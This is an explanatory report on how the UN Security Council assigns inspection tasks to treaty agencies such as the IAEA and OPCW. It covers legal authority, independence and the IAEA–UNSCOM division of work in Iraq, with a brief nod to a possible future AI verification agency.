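# Security Council mandates carried out by treaty agencies, from the IAEA in Iraq to a possible AI agency

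## What it means for the Security Council to give a task to a treaty agency

The United Nations Security Council has primary responsibility for international peace and security, but it has no permanent weapons inspectors. When it wants to know whether a country has given up a weapons programme, it can create a body for the purpose or ask an existing organisation. It has used existing organisations in three large cases: the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna for Iraq's nuclear programme from 1991 and Iran's from 2006, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague for Syria's chemical weapons from 2013. Both are treaty agencies, meaning that each has its own founding treaty, member states, governing body and budget.

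When the Security Council gives a task to a treaty agency, the agency's inspectors come under two authorities. Their treaty makes them answerable to the agency's member states, while the Council wants them to work on a problem defined by its own fifteen members, five of which can each block a decision. If states ever founded an agency to verify a treaty on artificial intelligence, the Council could give it tasks in the same way, and the founders would have to decide on what terms the Council could do so.

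### The Council, the veto and Chapter VII

China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States are permanent members of the Council. The General Assembly, where every UN member has a vote, elects the other ten members for two-year terms. Under the UN Charter, decisions on anything other than procedure need nine votes, including "the concurring votes of the permanent members", which gives each permanent member a veto. By long practice, an abstention does not count as a veto, so a permanent member has to vote against a resolution to stop it.

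UN members agree in Article 25 of the Charter to carry out the Council's decisions. The Council's strongest powers are in Chapter VII. Once it determines that there is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression, it can order measures short of force, such as cutting off trade or communications, or take military action if it considers those measures inadequate. The Charter bars the UN from intervening in matters within a state's domestic jurisdiction, except through enforcement measures under Chapter VII.

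The Security Council's decisions bind states under the UN Charter, but a treaty agency is not a UN member and never signed the Charter. The Council's drafters have therefore used different verbs for states and agencies. The UN Security Council's *Resolution 687 (1991)* set the terms of the ceasefire after Iraq's invasion of Kuwait. It "decides" that Iraq shall accept inspections and hand over its nuclear-weapon-usable material, but "requests" the IAEA's Director General to carry out the inspections. How free an agency is to decline such a request depends on its own treaty and on its relationship agreement, which sets out how it and the UN deal with each other.

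### How a treaty agency differs from a body of the Council's own

The IAEA and the OPCW have similar structures, set out in the IAEA Statute and in Article VIII of the Chemical Weapons Convention, the OPCW's founding treaty. In each agency, all member states meet in a conference, normally once a year, with one vote each. Between conferences, a smaller board directs the work. The IAEA's Board of Governors has 35 members, and the OPCW's Executive Council has 41. A Director General with a four-year term heads the secretariat of inspectors, scientists and administrators. The conference approves the budget, and members pay shares modelled on the UN's scale for its own dues.

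No state has a veto on the IAEA Board or the OPCW Executive Council. The IAEA Board settles most questions by a simple majority of those voting, while the OPCW Executive Council needs two-thirds of its whole membership, or 28 votes out of 41, on matters of substance. On 9 September 2026 the IAEA Board voted 23 to 3 to report Iran to the Security Council for failing to meet its obligations to inspectors, with Russia and China voting against. Either country can veto Security Council action on the report, so the Arms Control Association judged action unlikely in *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026).

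The Security Council can set up a subsidiary organ by resolution under Article 29 of the Charter, and can change or abolish it the same way. Such a body has no treaty or members' conference of its own. In 1991 the Council had one formed, the Special Commission (UNSCOM), to rid Iraq of chemical and biological weapons and longer-range missiles, and to help the IAEA with the nuclear work. According to the United Nations history of the commission, the Secretary-General appointed an Executive Chairman and twenty other members, and the chairman reported to the Council. UN members' regular dues did not pay for the commission. In December 1999 the Council replaced it with a new commission, UNMOVIC, through a single resolution.

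The Council could not do that to the IAEA. Amending the IAEA Statute requires a two-thirds vote in the agency's General Conference and then acceptance by two-thirds of all its members, each through its own constitutional process. A treaty agency therefore survives any dispute in the Council, and it brings its own rules, which the Council did not write, to any task the Council gives it.

The IAEA is not a specialised agency of the UN, though writers on the subject often call it one. Rolf Ekéus, who worked beside the IAEA while chairing the Special Commission for its first six years, does so in *The United Nations Special Commission and the Iraq Action Team*, an essay for the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI. The Charter uses the term for agencies, such as the World Health Organization, that have wide responsibilities in "economic, social, cultural, educational, health, and related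 fields" and an agreement with the UN's Economic and Social Council. The Economic and Social Council may coordinate their work through consultation and recommendations, and the General Assembly examines their administrative budgets.

The IAEA is not a UN specialised agency, and neither is the OPCW. The IAEA describes itself in *United Nations system* as "an autonomous international organization within the United Nations system". It has a separate agreement with the UN, made under its own Statute. *Co-operation Agreements Between the Agency, the United Nations and Specialized Agencies* lists that agreement under a different heading from those with the specialised agencies. The distinction matters for Council tasks because the IAEA's Statute requires it to notify the Council directly when its work raises questions within the Council's competence.

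### What the agencies do in ordinary times

The IAEA has promoted the peaceful use of nuclear energy since 1957 and checks that states do not use it to make weapons. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them, and each concludes a safeguards agreement with the IAEA. The state declares its nuclear material, and inspectors visit to check the declaration. If they find a breach, they report it to the Director General, who passes the report to the Board of Governors. The Board calls on the state to remedy the breach and reports it to all IAEA members, the General Assembly and the Security Council.

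The OPCW does comparable work under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997. Its inspectors watch states destroy their declared chemical weapons, and they visit chemical plants to check that production is for permitted purposes. Its members wanted restrained inspections, so the OPCW must verify "in the least intrusive manner possible" consistent with doing the job on time and properly. In cases of particular gravity and urgency, the OPCW Executive Council brings the matter directly to the General Assembly and the Security Council.

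Both agencies have an ordinary route for bringing a problem to the Council. A Council task starts with the Council, which asks the agency or its head to do work beyond the agency's treaty duties or alongside them.

### Why the Council borrows an agency

The obvious reason for the Security Council to give a task to a treaty agency is that the agency already employs inspectors. The Council can create a commission quickly, but building an inspectorate takes longer. It adopted resolution 687 on 3 April 1991, and the Special Commission had its members by 1 May. The commission drew on governments for most of its expertise, and by the end of 1999 more than a thousand people from over 40 countries had served on its inspection teams. A treaty agency also has laboratories and established procedures for handling samples, which are important when the inspected state disputes a result.

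An agency also has an existing legal relationship with the state. Iraq had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and had a safeguards agreement, so the IAEA already held Iraq's declarations. The Council built on this when it asked the Director General for a plan of ongoing monitoring, the long-term checking that banned work does not restart. The plan had to include an inventory of all nuclear material in Iraq subject to the agency's verification. But routine safeguards gave inspectors little power to inspect places Iraq had not declared, and in May 1991 the UN negotiated an exchange of letters with Iraq that set out much wider rights of entry, movement and sampling for inspectors, including IAEA staff.

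A Council mandate mainly gives the agency legal force against the inspected state. The Council can demand access on terms that no state accepts in an ordinary safeguards agreement. When it sent inspectors back to Iraq in 2002, it demanded "immediate, unimpeded, unconditional, and unrestricted access" to any site they wished to see, as the IAEA's *United Nations Weapons Inspectorate for Iraq* (2002) records.

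Sometimes no treaty agency exists for the Council to use. In 1991 the Chemical Weapons Convention was still being negotiated, and the Council urged diplomats to finish it in the preamble to resolution 687. Because the OPCW did not yet exist, the Council created its own commission to deal with Iraq's chemical weapons. By the time the Council took up Syria's chemical weapons, the OPCW had been operating for sixteen years. There is still no comparable agency for biological weapons.

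Ekéus doubts that a treaty agency is suited to coercive work at all. By his account, the Council deliberately gave the Iraq task to the IAEA's Director General rather than to the agency as an institution, because the agency's conference and Board could not adapt to the operations the Council had in mind. The work was also likely to involve weapons design, where inspectors' own knowledge becomes a proliferation risk. The Director General set up a separate unit, the Action Team, outside the agency's Department of Safeguards. The team later uncovered uranium enrichment work that earlier IAEA safeguards inspections had missed.

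Ekéus ran the Council's own body and argues for a permanent one, so he is not neutral on who should do such work. But the missed enrichment programme is a matter of record, and it weakens the argument for relying on a treaty agency's trained staff. Inspectors who are good at checking declared material may have little practice in finding what a government has hidden.

### The three cases

| Case | Who asked | Who did the work | Who received the reports |
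|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq, from 1991 | The Council, addressing the IAEA's Director General | The IAEA's Action Team, with the Special Commission's help; the Special Commission alone handled chemical, biological and missile work | The Council |
| Iran, from 2006 | The Council, addressing the IAEA's Director General, after the IAEA Board had reported Iran to it | The IAEA's regular safeguards inspectors | The IAEA Board and the Council, in parallel |
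| Syria, from 2013 | The OPCW Executive Council and the Council, in decisions of the same day | OPCW inspectors, at first in a joint mission with the UN | The OPCW Executive Council, and the Council through the UN Secretary-General |

The last column shows the largest change. In Iraq, the Action Team reported its findings to the Director General, who passed them to the Council. The Council, not the IAEA's governing board, had commissioned them. For Iran, the Council included the board. In *S/RES/1696 (2006)*, it asked the Director General to report to the IAEA Board "and in parallel" to the Council. In parallel reporting, both bodies get the same document at the same time.

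Neither the Syrian nor the Iranian case was closed by late 2026. In July the OPCW Executive Council restored Syria's rights and privileges in the organisation, Syria's state news agency reported (Eyon 2026, *OPCW restores Syria's rights and privileges with broad international support*). In September Syria's UN ambassador announced the start of a chemical destruction operation, according to the same agency (Hadawe 2026, *Olabi*). In Iran, inspectors had not seen the nuclear sites that Israel and the United States bombed in June 2025. The IAEA's only inspections in the latest quarter were at the undamaged Bushehr power plant, Reuters reported (Murphy 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*).

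### Four tests of independence

The IAEA Statute forbids the Director General and staff to seek or receive instructions "from any source external to the Agency". The Chemical Weapons Convention has nearly the same rule for the OPCW, and under both treaties member states promise not to try to influence the staff. On a plain reading, the rule covers the Council, which is as external to either agency as any single government. Each agency's own governing board can still direct its staff. An agency that is independent in this sense can work for the Council without taking the Council's orders, and four questions help to tell whether it has done so.

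The best evidence that an agency decided for itself whether to accept a task is a recorded decision by its governing board, made when the board could still have refused or set conditions. This is harder to judge when the Security Council sends its request straight to the Director General, as it did in 1991. The IAEA Statute puts the Director General under the Board's "authority" and "control", so the Director General's agreement may or may not count as the agency's.

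The Council may draw whatever political conclusion it likes from an agency's report, but the agency should write its own findings. It is a problem if a government can influence what inspectors write about what they saw, or withhold the report. This pressure can come from the agency's own board as easily as from the Council, since governments sit on both. Reporting to both bodies in parallel gives some protection, because neither receives a version the other has already edited.

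One test is whether an agency's money, staff and information come without conditions. Members pay dues to an agency on a fixed scale, whatever its inspectors find, but the Council can assign a task without providing any such income. The Special Commission relied on Iraqi assets and voluntary contributions for money, and governments lent it aircraft, equipment and experts worth about twice its cash spending. A government can take back an aircraft it has lent, or withhold some of its intelligence. An agency that accepts outside help can still pass this test, depending on the terms of the help and whether the agency could carry on if one giver withdrew.

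A Council task can harm the agency's ordinary treaty work. It can draw inspectors away from routine visits. It can also make members who dislike what the Council is doing trust the agency less, and this damage is harder to measure. After the Board's vote in September 2026, Iran, Russia and China jointly complained that reporting Iran to the Council "risks politicizing" a technical matter. The complaint served their interests, and the Statute requires the Board to report breaches to the Council. Still, an agency that inspects by agreement depends on governments believing that its routine visits have no other purpose. A state that no longer believes this can restrict access, even to places the Council never asked about.

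## Establishing that the Council may ask and the agency may accept

The Security Council needs authority under the UN Charter to impose inspections on a state, and the agency needs authority under its own treaty to carry them out. The Council can pass a resolution that binds the inspected state and still ask the agency to do something its treaty doesn't allow, so a designer has to check both the Charter and the agency's treaty.

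### What the Council can require of a state

Article 41 of the United Nations Charter gives examples of the measures short of force that the Council can order. The examples do not include weapons inspections or the destruction of a state's arsenal. The Council imposed both on Iraq in 1991, which raised the question of whether Chapter VII gave it the power to do so.

Marauhn (1992), in *The Implementation of Disarmament and Arms Control Obligations Imposed upon Iraq*, concluded that the UN Charter allowed the Security Council to impose disarmament on Iraq. He found no evidence that the drafters meant the Charter's examples of Council measures as a complete list. He also relied on a 1962 opinion of the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, which presumes that an action is within the UN's powers if it is appropriate to one of the UN's stated purposes. The Court held in 1986 that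 international law does not limit a state's weapons unless the state has accepted a limit. But the Council could still find that particular weapons, in particular circumstances, threatened the peace, and resolution 687 repeatedly linked Iraq's weapons to its attack on Kuwait.

Marauhn was less comfortable with the controls that were to follow disarmament. Ongoing monitoring reached far beyond the situation in 1991, and he thought it was "not easily subsumed" under Article 39, which covers threats to the peace. He also argued that the Council's measures had to be proportional, so it could not have disarmed Iraq completely while ignoring the country's legitimate security interests. No court routinely reviews the Council on such points, but his doubt is still useful to a drafter because a finding under Article 39 that justifies inspections for one year may not justify them for twenty.

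Article 24 of the UN Charter requires the Security Council to act in accordance with the UN's purposes and principles. *Legal Nature of the Security Council*, a chapter in Wood and Sthoeger's *The UN Security Council and International Law*, places the Council "first and foremost" under the Charter. The book also describes the view of some writers that the Council is a purely political body that no law restrains.

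Within those limits, Council decisions bind every UN member under Article 25, even when they impose no sanctions or military measures. In its 1971 opinion on Namibia, the International Court of Justice reasoned that Article 25 would be superfluous if it covered only enforcement decisions, since Articles 48 and 49 already make those binding. The Court added that one has to study a resolution's language to know whether it binds.

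Under Article 103 of the Charter, a UN member's Charter obligations prevail when they conflict with its obligations under another international agreement. If a state's safeguards agreement limits where inspectors may go, and the Council then orders the state to open every site, the state cannot rely on the agreement to refuse. But Article 103 does not enlarge an agency's powers, because it ranks only the obligations of UN members.

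### Whether the Council can bind the agency itself

The UN Charter links the Council to bodies such as the IAEA in Article 48(2), which requires UN members to carry out the Council's decisions directly and "through their action in the appropriate international agencies". A government with a seat on the IAEA Board, for example, would have to use its vote there to help carry out a binding decision.

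Lawyers who think the Council can bind an agency start from this clause. Nearly all the agency's members are UN members, and these lawyers argue that states should not be able to escape a Charter duty by acting together through an organisation they founded. The Council has sometimes written as if it had authority over organisations. When it imposed sanctions on Libya in resolution 748 of 1992, it called upon all states and "all international organizations" to act in accordance with the resolution.

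The case against an agency being bound by Council decisions is that Articles 25 and 48(2) of the UN Charter put the duty to carry them out on UN members, and an agency is not one. It is a separate legal person, and a treaty generally does not bind an organisation that has not consented to it. Some of the agency's members may also be outside the UN, as the IAEA Statute expressly allows.

Practice mostly fits this second reading. *Article 48*, the 1970 to 1978 entry in the UN's record of how its organs have applied the Charter, records no decision explicitly taken under the article and no constitutional argument about its meaning. It does list resolution 277 of 1970, on the white-minority regime in Southern Rhodesia, in which the Council addressed the member states of international organisations, not the organisations themselves. Similarly, in its 1947 agreement with the UN, the World Bank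 takes note of its members' duty under Article 48(2) and promises only to have "due regard" for the Council's decisions on sanctions and force.

The better view is that the Charter alone does not bind a treaty agency. But an agency can bind itself by promising in its relationship agreement to help the Council, as both the IAEA and the OPCW have done.

The phrase "requests the Director General" largely reflects the agency's separate status and the Director General's role in running the inspectors. Despite its polite wording, the request also has the legal effect of triggering the IAEA's promise to help the Council "at its request".

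Article 48(2) of the UN Charter obliges members to carry out the Council's "decisions", and on an ordinary reading a request to an agency's head is not a decision. Governments on the agency's governing board could then vote against the task without breaching the Charter. To bind their votes, the Council has to add a paragraph to its resolution deciding that UN members shall support the work in the agency's organs.

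### What the IAEA's members agreed to

Article III of the IAEA Statute, which sets out the agency's functions, does not list the Council among those who may request its services. The agency may apply safeguards to its own projects, to arrangements between states when the parties ask, or "at the request of a State" to that state's own nuclear activities. Article III.D requires the agency to act with "due observance of the sovereign rights of States", subject to the Statute and to its agreements with them. On these clauses alone, coercive inspection appears to fall outside the agency's role.

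Other parts of the Statute support the opposite reading. Article III.B.1 requires the IAEA to act in conformity with UN policies "furthering the establishment of safeguarded worldwide disarmament". Articles III.B.4 and XII.C require it to notify the Council and report breaches to it. Article XII.C gives the Board only modest measures of its own. The Board can cut assistance to the state and ask for the return of materials, and the agency can suspend a member's privileges, but none of these measures gives inspectors access to a building the state has closed to them. The Statute therefore leaves coercion to the Council, but it does not address whether the Council may then send the agency back in.

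The 1957 relationship agreement fills most of that gap. Under Article IX, the agency "shall co-operate with the Security Council" by furnishing, on request, "such information and assistance as may be required" for maintaining or restoring international peace and security (IAEA, *The Texts of the Agency's Agreements with the United Nations*, 1959).

The meaning of "assistance" is open to argument. On a broad reading, the agency must supply whatever the Council decides it requires. A narrower reading starts from Article I, in which the UN recognises that the agency will function "under its Statute as an autonomous international organization", and would oblige the agency to give only the help that its Statute already allows. Article V gives the narrower reading some support, because it requires the agency only to "consider" UN resolutions and, if asked, to report on what it has done in accordance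 with its Statute. But Article V covers resolutions of the General Assembly and of any UN council, while Article IX was written for the Security Council alone. A specific clause normally prevails over a general one, so the IAEA would find it hard to refuse a request for inspections of a familiar kind, though it would have much better grounds for refusing to do something its inspectors have never done.

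The IAEA has the most reason to ask the International Court of Justice whether it may accept a Council mandate, but it cannot put the question itself. Article X of its relationship agreement with the United Nations lets it seek advisory opinions from the Court, except on "the mutual relationships of the Agency and the United Nations". The General Assembly or the Council could ask instead.

Confidential information is a less obvious problem. Article II protects information members give the agency in confidence, but makes that protection "subject to the provisions of Article IX". A state that hands its nuclear records to the IAEA for routine safeguards therefore has no absolute guarantee under this agreement that the Council will not see them.

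### What the OPCW's members agreed to

The Chemical Weapons Convention contains a clearer route for new work. Under Article VIII, the OPCW's secretariat carries out the verification that the Convention prescribes and any other functions that the members' conference or the OPCW Executive Council delegates to it. Inspectors can therefore act on a Security Council request once either body adopts it. Without that step, the rule against outside instructions prevents them from doing so.

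Article XII, *Measures to Redress a Situation and to Ensure Compliance, Including Sanctions*, shows the limits of the agency's own authority. The conference can restrict or suspend a member's rights under the Convention. It can also recommend collective measures to the other members if a banned activity may seriously damage the Convention's purpose. Like the OPCW Executive Council, it must refer especially grave cases to the UN.

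The conference first used its power to recommend collective measures in November 2023, against Syria. It recommended that members, "in accordance with national laws", prevent transfers to Syria of certain precursor chemicals and of equipment that could make chemical weapons (OPCW, 2023). A Chapter VII resolution could have ordered every UN member to impose the same embargo.

The Convention provides in advance for one kind of UN request. Under *Investigations in Cases of Alleged Use of Chemical Weapons*, a part of the Convention's Verification Annex, the OPCW must cooperate closely with the UN Secretary-General when the alleged use involves a state outside the Convention or takes place in territory that no member controls. If asked, it must also "put its resources at the disposal of the Secretary-General". The request comes from the Secretary-General rather than the Council, and the clause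 covers only investigations of alleged use, so it does not extend to removing or destroying an arsenal.

For anything wider, the OPCW depends on its relationship agreement. The text that the OPCW (2000) approved for signature follows the IAEA's model, but it was written after the Iraq inspections of the 1990s and leaves more control with the OPCW's member states.

| Subject | IAEA agreement, 1957 | OPCW agreement, 2000 |
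|---|---|---|
| Status | "autonomous" | "independent, autonomous" |
| UN disarmament policy | The agency acts "in conformity with" it | The agency acts "with due regard to" it |
| Help for the Council | "such information and assistance as may be required" | The same, but "within its competence and in accordance with the provisions of the Convention" |
| Director General's appearances before the Council | At the Council's invitation, on matters within the agency's competence | At the Council's invitation, "as duly mandated by the Executive Council" |
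| UN resolutions | The agency "shall consider" them | The Director-General brings them to the agency's relevant organs |
| Extra costs | The two sides consult on the "most equitable" way to finance special services | "separate arrangements" |

The words "within its competence" mean that the OPCW owes the Council only help that the Convention allows it to give, a point the IAEA agreement leaves open. The OPCW agreement therefore also protects confidential data better than the IAEA agreement does. Both make confidentiality subject to the duty to assist the Council, but the OPCW's duty is itself subject to the Convention, including its rules on confidential information.

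Neither agreement commits the UN to pay for a Council task. They require the two sides to discuss funding or settle it separately, so the agency has to negotiate payment after the Council has announced the work.

Similar clauses exist outside disarmament. The International Seabed Authority, which deals with deep-sea mining, has an agreement with the UN that includes an article headed "Assistance to the Security Council" (International Seabed Authority, 2022).

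### A treaty that writes Council tasks in

The treaty that founded the International Criminal Court lets the Security Council refer situations to the court. The court is a treaty body with its own members and budget, though it does not do verification. It tries individuals for genocide, war crimes, crimes against humanity and aggression.

Article 13(b) of the Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty that founded the International Criminal Court, lets the Council refer a "situation" to the court's Prosecutor when acting under Chapter VII. The referral can cover crimes in a country that never joined the court. The court still chooses which cases to pursue. The Prosecutor assesses whether there is a reasonable basis to investigate, and the judges decide whether to issue arrest warrants.

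Article 16, by contrast, lets the Council stop the court from beginning or continuing an investigation or prosecution for twelve months by requesting this in a Chapter VII resolution. The Council can renew the request. The request binds the court because its member states agreed in advance to give it that effect. The veto helps the court here, since any permanent member can block a pause.

Under Article 115(b), the court's income includes UN funds, in particular for "expenses incurred due to referrals by the Security Council". The General Assembly must approve those funds.

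The Council has made two referrals. It referred the situation in Darfur, Sudan, in March 2005 (resolution 1593), with eleven votes in favour and four abstentions, including those of China and the United States. It referred Libya unanimously in February 2011 (resolution 1970). Neither country had joined the court. In both resolutions the Council stated that the UN would pay none of the expenses, leaving them to the parties to the Rome Statute and any states that volunteered. It also tried to exempt personnel from most other non-member countries from the court's jurisdiction when they served in operations authorised by the Council or the African Union.

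The court's members have paid for both referrals. The Council's refusal was legally odd, since Article 17 of the Charter gives the General Assembly control of the UN budget and the Rome Statute also leaves the question to the General Assembly. But the court could not make the General Assembly pay. The court's separate agreement with the UN leaves the conditions for any funding to later arrangements, much as the OPCW's does.

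The Rome Statute removes doubt about whether the court may accept work from the Council, but the promised funding depended on a body that the statute's parties did not control. A treaty can bind the agency it creates and the states that join it, so drafters who want the Council to pay for what it orders have to attach the condition to the agency's work, for example by letting the agency delay the work until it has the funds.

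### The objection that the members never agreed

A member state can object that an agency may not act for the Council in ways the agency's members never agreed to. For example, a state that joined the IAEA for help with nuclear medicine could say that it never agreed to finance the forced disarmament of another member. The objection rests on the well-established principle that international organisations have the powers their founding states gave them. The International Court of Justice applied this principle in 1996, when it declined to answer a question from the World Health Organization about the legality of using nuclear weapons because the question was outside the organisation's functions.

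One reply is that the members did agree. The IAEA's General Conference approved the relationship agreement, which includes the duty to assist the Council, on 23 October 1957. The OPCW's conference approved its agreement on 17 May 2001, according to the OPCW. This reply is strong for inspections and reports but weaker for tasks that nobody had in mind, because members who consented to "assistance" did not consent to everything the Council might later call by that name.

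Supporters of a broad mandate also rely on implied powers. In the same 1996 opinion, the Court accepted that an organisation may have powers its treaty does not mention if it needs them to achieve its objectives. The argument depends on how close the new task is to the agency's existing work. Taking custody of nuclear material is fairly close for the IAEA, whose Statute already provides for storing such material and guarding it against theft. Dismantling missiles would be far outside the agency's existing work.

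The most persuasive reply distinguishes power over the state from the agency's capacity to do the work. As Marauhn points out, Iraq's duties under resolution 687 came from the Council's mandatory measures, not from a treaty. Because the Council had already ordered Iraq to allow inspections, the IAEA needed only the legal capacity to carry them out, not its own power to compel access. This also answers much of the concern about sovereign rights under Article III.D, since the Charter's protection of domestic affairs does not extend to Chapter VII enforcement.

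The objection remains, however, because the Council can make a state submit to inspectors but cannot change what kind of organisation they work for. A vote of the agency's governing board cannot change that either, though it can supply missing authorisation. For example, the IAEA's Director General undertook to monitor Iran's 2015 nuclear commitments "subject to the authorization of the Board of Governors" (IAEA, *Verification and Monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran*, 2015). But the Board's authority comes from the Statute, so work that no reading of the Statute allows needs an amendment or another organisation.

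An IAEA member that disputes the agency's authority to accept a Council mandate can invoke Article XVII of the Statute. Under that article, disputes over the Statute's interpretation go to the International Court of Justice if the parties cannot settle them by negotiation or agree on another method. A weak legal basis is therefore a practical risk, particularly when the inspected state is itself a member.

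### A checklist for the legal basis

Someone reviewing a proposed Council task can work through these questions in order:

1. Which paragraph of the resolution obliges the state to accept the work, and does the Council "decide" it or only "call upon" the state?
2. Has the Council identified a threat to the peace that still justifies the measures it wants, including any long-term monitoring?
3. Which clause of the agency's treaty covers each activity, taking inspection, sampling, custody and destruction separately?
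4. Does the relationship agreement oblige the agency to help the Council, and does it limit that help to the agency's competence?
5. Which organ of the agency can accept the task, and will it do so before the work starts?
6. Who has agreed to pay, and does that body control the money?

The legal basis is probably weak if the agency can cite only the Council's resolution and no clause of its own treaty. It is also weak if the resolution creates duties for the agency but none for the inspected state, because inspectors then have no right of entry. If the treaty gives the decision to a governing board but the Director General accepts alone, every later finding is open to challenge. If a resolution uses vague verbs, such as asking the agency to "support" or "facilitate" disarmament, the Council and the agency may each believe that the other is responsible for the hardest part.

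## Dividing the work between the IAEA and the Special Commission in Iraq

Before the Security Council adopted resolution 687, its members disagreed about who should inspect Iraq's nuclear sites. In *Iraq Disarmed*, his memoir of running the Special Commission, Ekéus (2023) writes that the United States wanted the commission to do the nuclear work along with everything else. The IAEA had missed Iraq's secret nuclear work before the war, and had even praised the country's record as "exemplary". France and Britain insisted on a role for the IAEA. The Council compromised by giving the task to the agency's Director General, Hans Blix, instead of the agency itself.

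The IAEA also lobbied for itself. Demetrius Perricos, a Greek inspector who had joined the agency in 1972, recalls the negotiations in *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, a series of video interviews by the US Pacific Northwest National Laboratory. Blix sent him to New York with Mohamed ElBaradei, then the agency's legal director, to make sure the IAEA "retained its rights". They met Robert Gallucci, an American diplomat who was helping to draft the resolution. Perricos remembers a guarantee that the IAEA would do the nuclear part without "too many interferences" from the UN, which would supply the logistics.

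Perricos described the conversation many years later, and the Council wrote no such guarantee into the resolution. It gave the nuclear inspections to Blix but also gave the Special Commission a part in them. Gallucci became the commission's deputy head that April.

### The tasks in resolution 687

In paragraphs 9 to 13 of the resolution, the UN Security Council divided the work mainly by type of weapon. But only the commission could designate undeclared sites, even nuclear ones, which inspectors could then enter.

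| Task | Nuclear | Chemical, biological and missile |
|---|---|---|
| Receive Iraq's declaration, due within 15 days | Secretary-General and Director General | Secretary-General |
| Designate undeclared sites | Special Commission | Special Commission |
| Inspect | Director General, with the commission's help | Special Commission |
| Plan the destruction or removal of banned items, within 45 days | Director General | Secretary-General |
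| Carry out that plan, within 45 days of the Council's approval | Director General, with the commission's help | Special Commission; Iraq destroys its missiles under supervision |
| Plan ongoing monitoring, within 120 days | Director General | Secretary-General, consulting the commission |

The Special Commission's power to designate sites mattered from the start because Iraq's declarations were false. On 18 April 1991 Iraq stated that it had nothing to declare. After the IAEA objected, Iraq sent a list of nuclear material and facilities on 27 April. In *An Overview of the IAEA Action Team Activities in Iraq*, Dillon and Baute call this list reasonably accurate about the assets that Iraq had previously presented as peaceful. But the list left out the sites Iraq had built for its secret weapons programme, such as the enrichment plant at Tarmiya and the weapons centre at Al Atheer. Under resolution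 687, IAEA inspectors could visit those sites only after the commission had designated them.

Blix met both of the Council's planning deadlines. He sent the destruction plan on 15 May and the monitoring plan on 29 July, according to the chronology in *Iraq's Non-Compliance with Its Safeguards Obligations* (IAEA, 1991). The deadline for the destruction itself was unrealistic. The Council approved the plan on 17 June in resolution 699, so the work was due by 1 August, when inspectors were still discovering what Iraq had. They went on destroying equipment until November 1992, and the last reactor fuel that could be used in a weapon left Iraq in February 1994. Jacques Baute, who later led the IAEA's Iraq work, told PNNL that the job took closer to 15 years than the 15 and 45 days the Council had planned.

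### What resolutions 707 and 715 added

In August, after inspectors had caught Iraq hiding enrichment equipment, the UN Security Council adopted *Resolution 707 (1991)*. The Council condemned Iraq for violating resolution 687 and its IAEA safeguards agreement, and demanded a "full, final and complete disclosure" of its weapons programmes. It also ordered Iraq to stop all nuclear activity except the use of isotopes in medicine, agriculture and industry.

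That ban could end only after the Council determined that Iraq had complied with the Council's resolutions and the IAEA determined that Iraq had complied with its safeguards agreement. The Council also declared that Iraq no longer had any ownership interest in the nuclear items due for destruction or removal, which deprived Iraq of a possible objection to losing them.

On 11 October, in resolution 715, the UN Security Council approved one monitoring plan for the Special Commission and another for the IAEA. Dillon and Baute describe the IAEA's rights of access under its plan as "far beyond anything that a state would voluntarily concede". The commission kept the power to designate locations for inspection and could now designate them for overflights too. It was also to keep providing Blix with expertise, logistical support and information, but "by mutual agreement". This phrase, which was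 not in resolution 687, gave him some say over the help he received.

Resolution 715 also required the Secretary-General and Blix to report on the plans at least every six months. The inspectors' monitoring mandate was binding, but Iraq called the plans unlawful and rejected them for two years, accepting them only on 26 November 1993.

### The chain of authority

The Council addressed its nuclear requests to Blix "through the Secretary-General". Blix set up the Action Team on 15 April 1991 to plan and coordinate the work, and put Maurizio Zifferero, his deputy for research and isotopes, in charge. The inspectors' findings returned to the Council by the same route. For example, the United Nations' *Report on the 4th IAEA on-site inspection in Iraq* (1991) is a note from the Secretary-General to the Council, forwarding a letter from Blix with the inspection report enclosed. It is dated 28 August,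 two to three weeks after the inspectors finished.

The Special Commission was outside this reporting line. Ekéus writes that its chairman, unusually for the UN, was not subordinate to the Secretary-General. Resolution 687 gave the chairman no authority over Blix. But the Action Team could enter an undeclared site only if the commission designated it, and it relied on the commission for aircraft, vehicles and communications.

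The IAEA Board had no formal place in the chain either, although Blix kept it informed. On 6 May he told the Board that the relationship agreement, together with the Council's use of Chapter VII, required the agency to cooperate. The Board "noted with appreciation" what he had done. By then the Action Team had existed for three weeks, and its first inspection was eight days away.

The Board still had its ordinary treaty powers, and it used them when the inspections revealed breaches of Iraq's safeguards agreement. On 18 July 1991 it found Iraq in non-compliance and reported this to the Council, among others. The Board thus used evidence gathered for the Council to make a legal finding under the agency's own procedure.

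### Why the commission chose the sites

Ekéus, in his SIPRI essay, explains the rule on designation as a matter of sovereignty. He argues that the Council was not ready to give the IAEA or its Director General rights that could challenge Iraq's territorial integrity, and preferred to make its own subsidiary organ politically responsible for deciding when to search a place Iraq had not declared.

He bases this on the preamble to resolution 687, which affirms the sovereignty and territorial integrity of Kuwait and Iraq. But the Council did not connect that passage to designation, and his later memoir suggests a simpler motive. The United States distrusted the IAEA, which had failed to notice Iraq's programme, and had wanted the commission to do the whole job. Reserving designation for the commission gave Washington part of what it had asked for. It also fit the plan for the commission to be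 the main recipient of governments' intelligence, since a body choosing undeclared sites needs some reason to suspect them.

The arrangement had the political effect that Ekéus describes, though sovereignty may not have been the Council's real motive. Designating a site suggests that a government has lied about it. The commission could take responsibility for that accusation, while the IAEA had to keep working with governments worldwide under ordinary safeguards agreements. The disadvantage was that the nuclear inspectors depended on another organisation to decide where they could search.

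### How far the Action Team belonged to the IAEA

Ekéus and Perricos describe the Action Team differently. Ekéus places it outside the Department of Safeguards and argues in the SIPRI essay that the arrangement's special strength was that experts from outside the safeguards system led the inspections.

Perricos thought the work had to be based in the Department of Safeguards, because its inspectors were already trained and used to working together. He says Zifferero wanted him to move to the 28th floor of the agency's headquarters, but he refused and stayed on the 19th so that the colleagues he needed for inspections would not see him as a "foreign body". Blix agreed that the department would give priority to releasing anyone the team asked for.

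The evidence on the lines of command favours Ekéus. *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament* (Kelley, 2023), a study by a former deputy leader of the Action Team, places the team outside the normal IAEA structure. Perricos was on loan from the Department of Safeguards and did not officially report to it. The Action Team was responsible even for the routine accounting of Iraq's nuclear material, and the results did not go into the agency's safeguards system.

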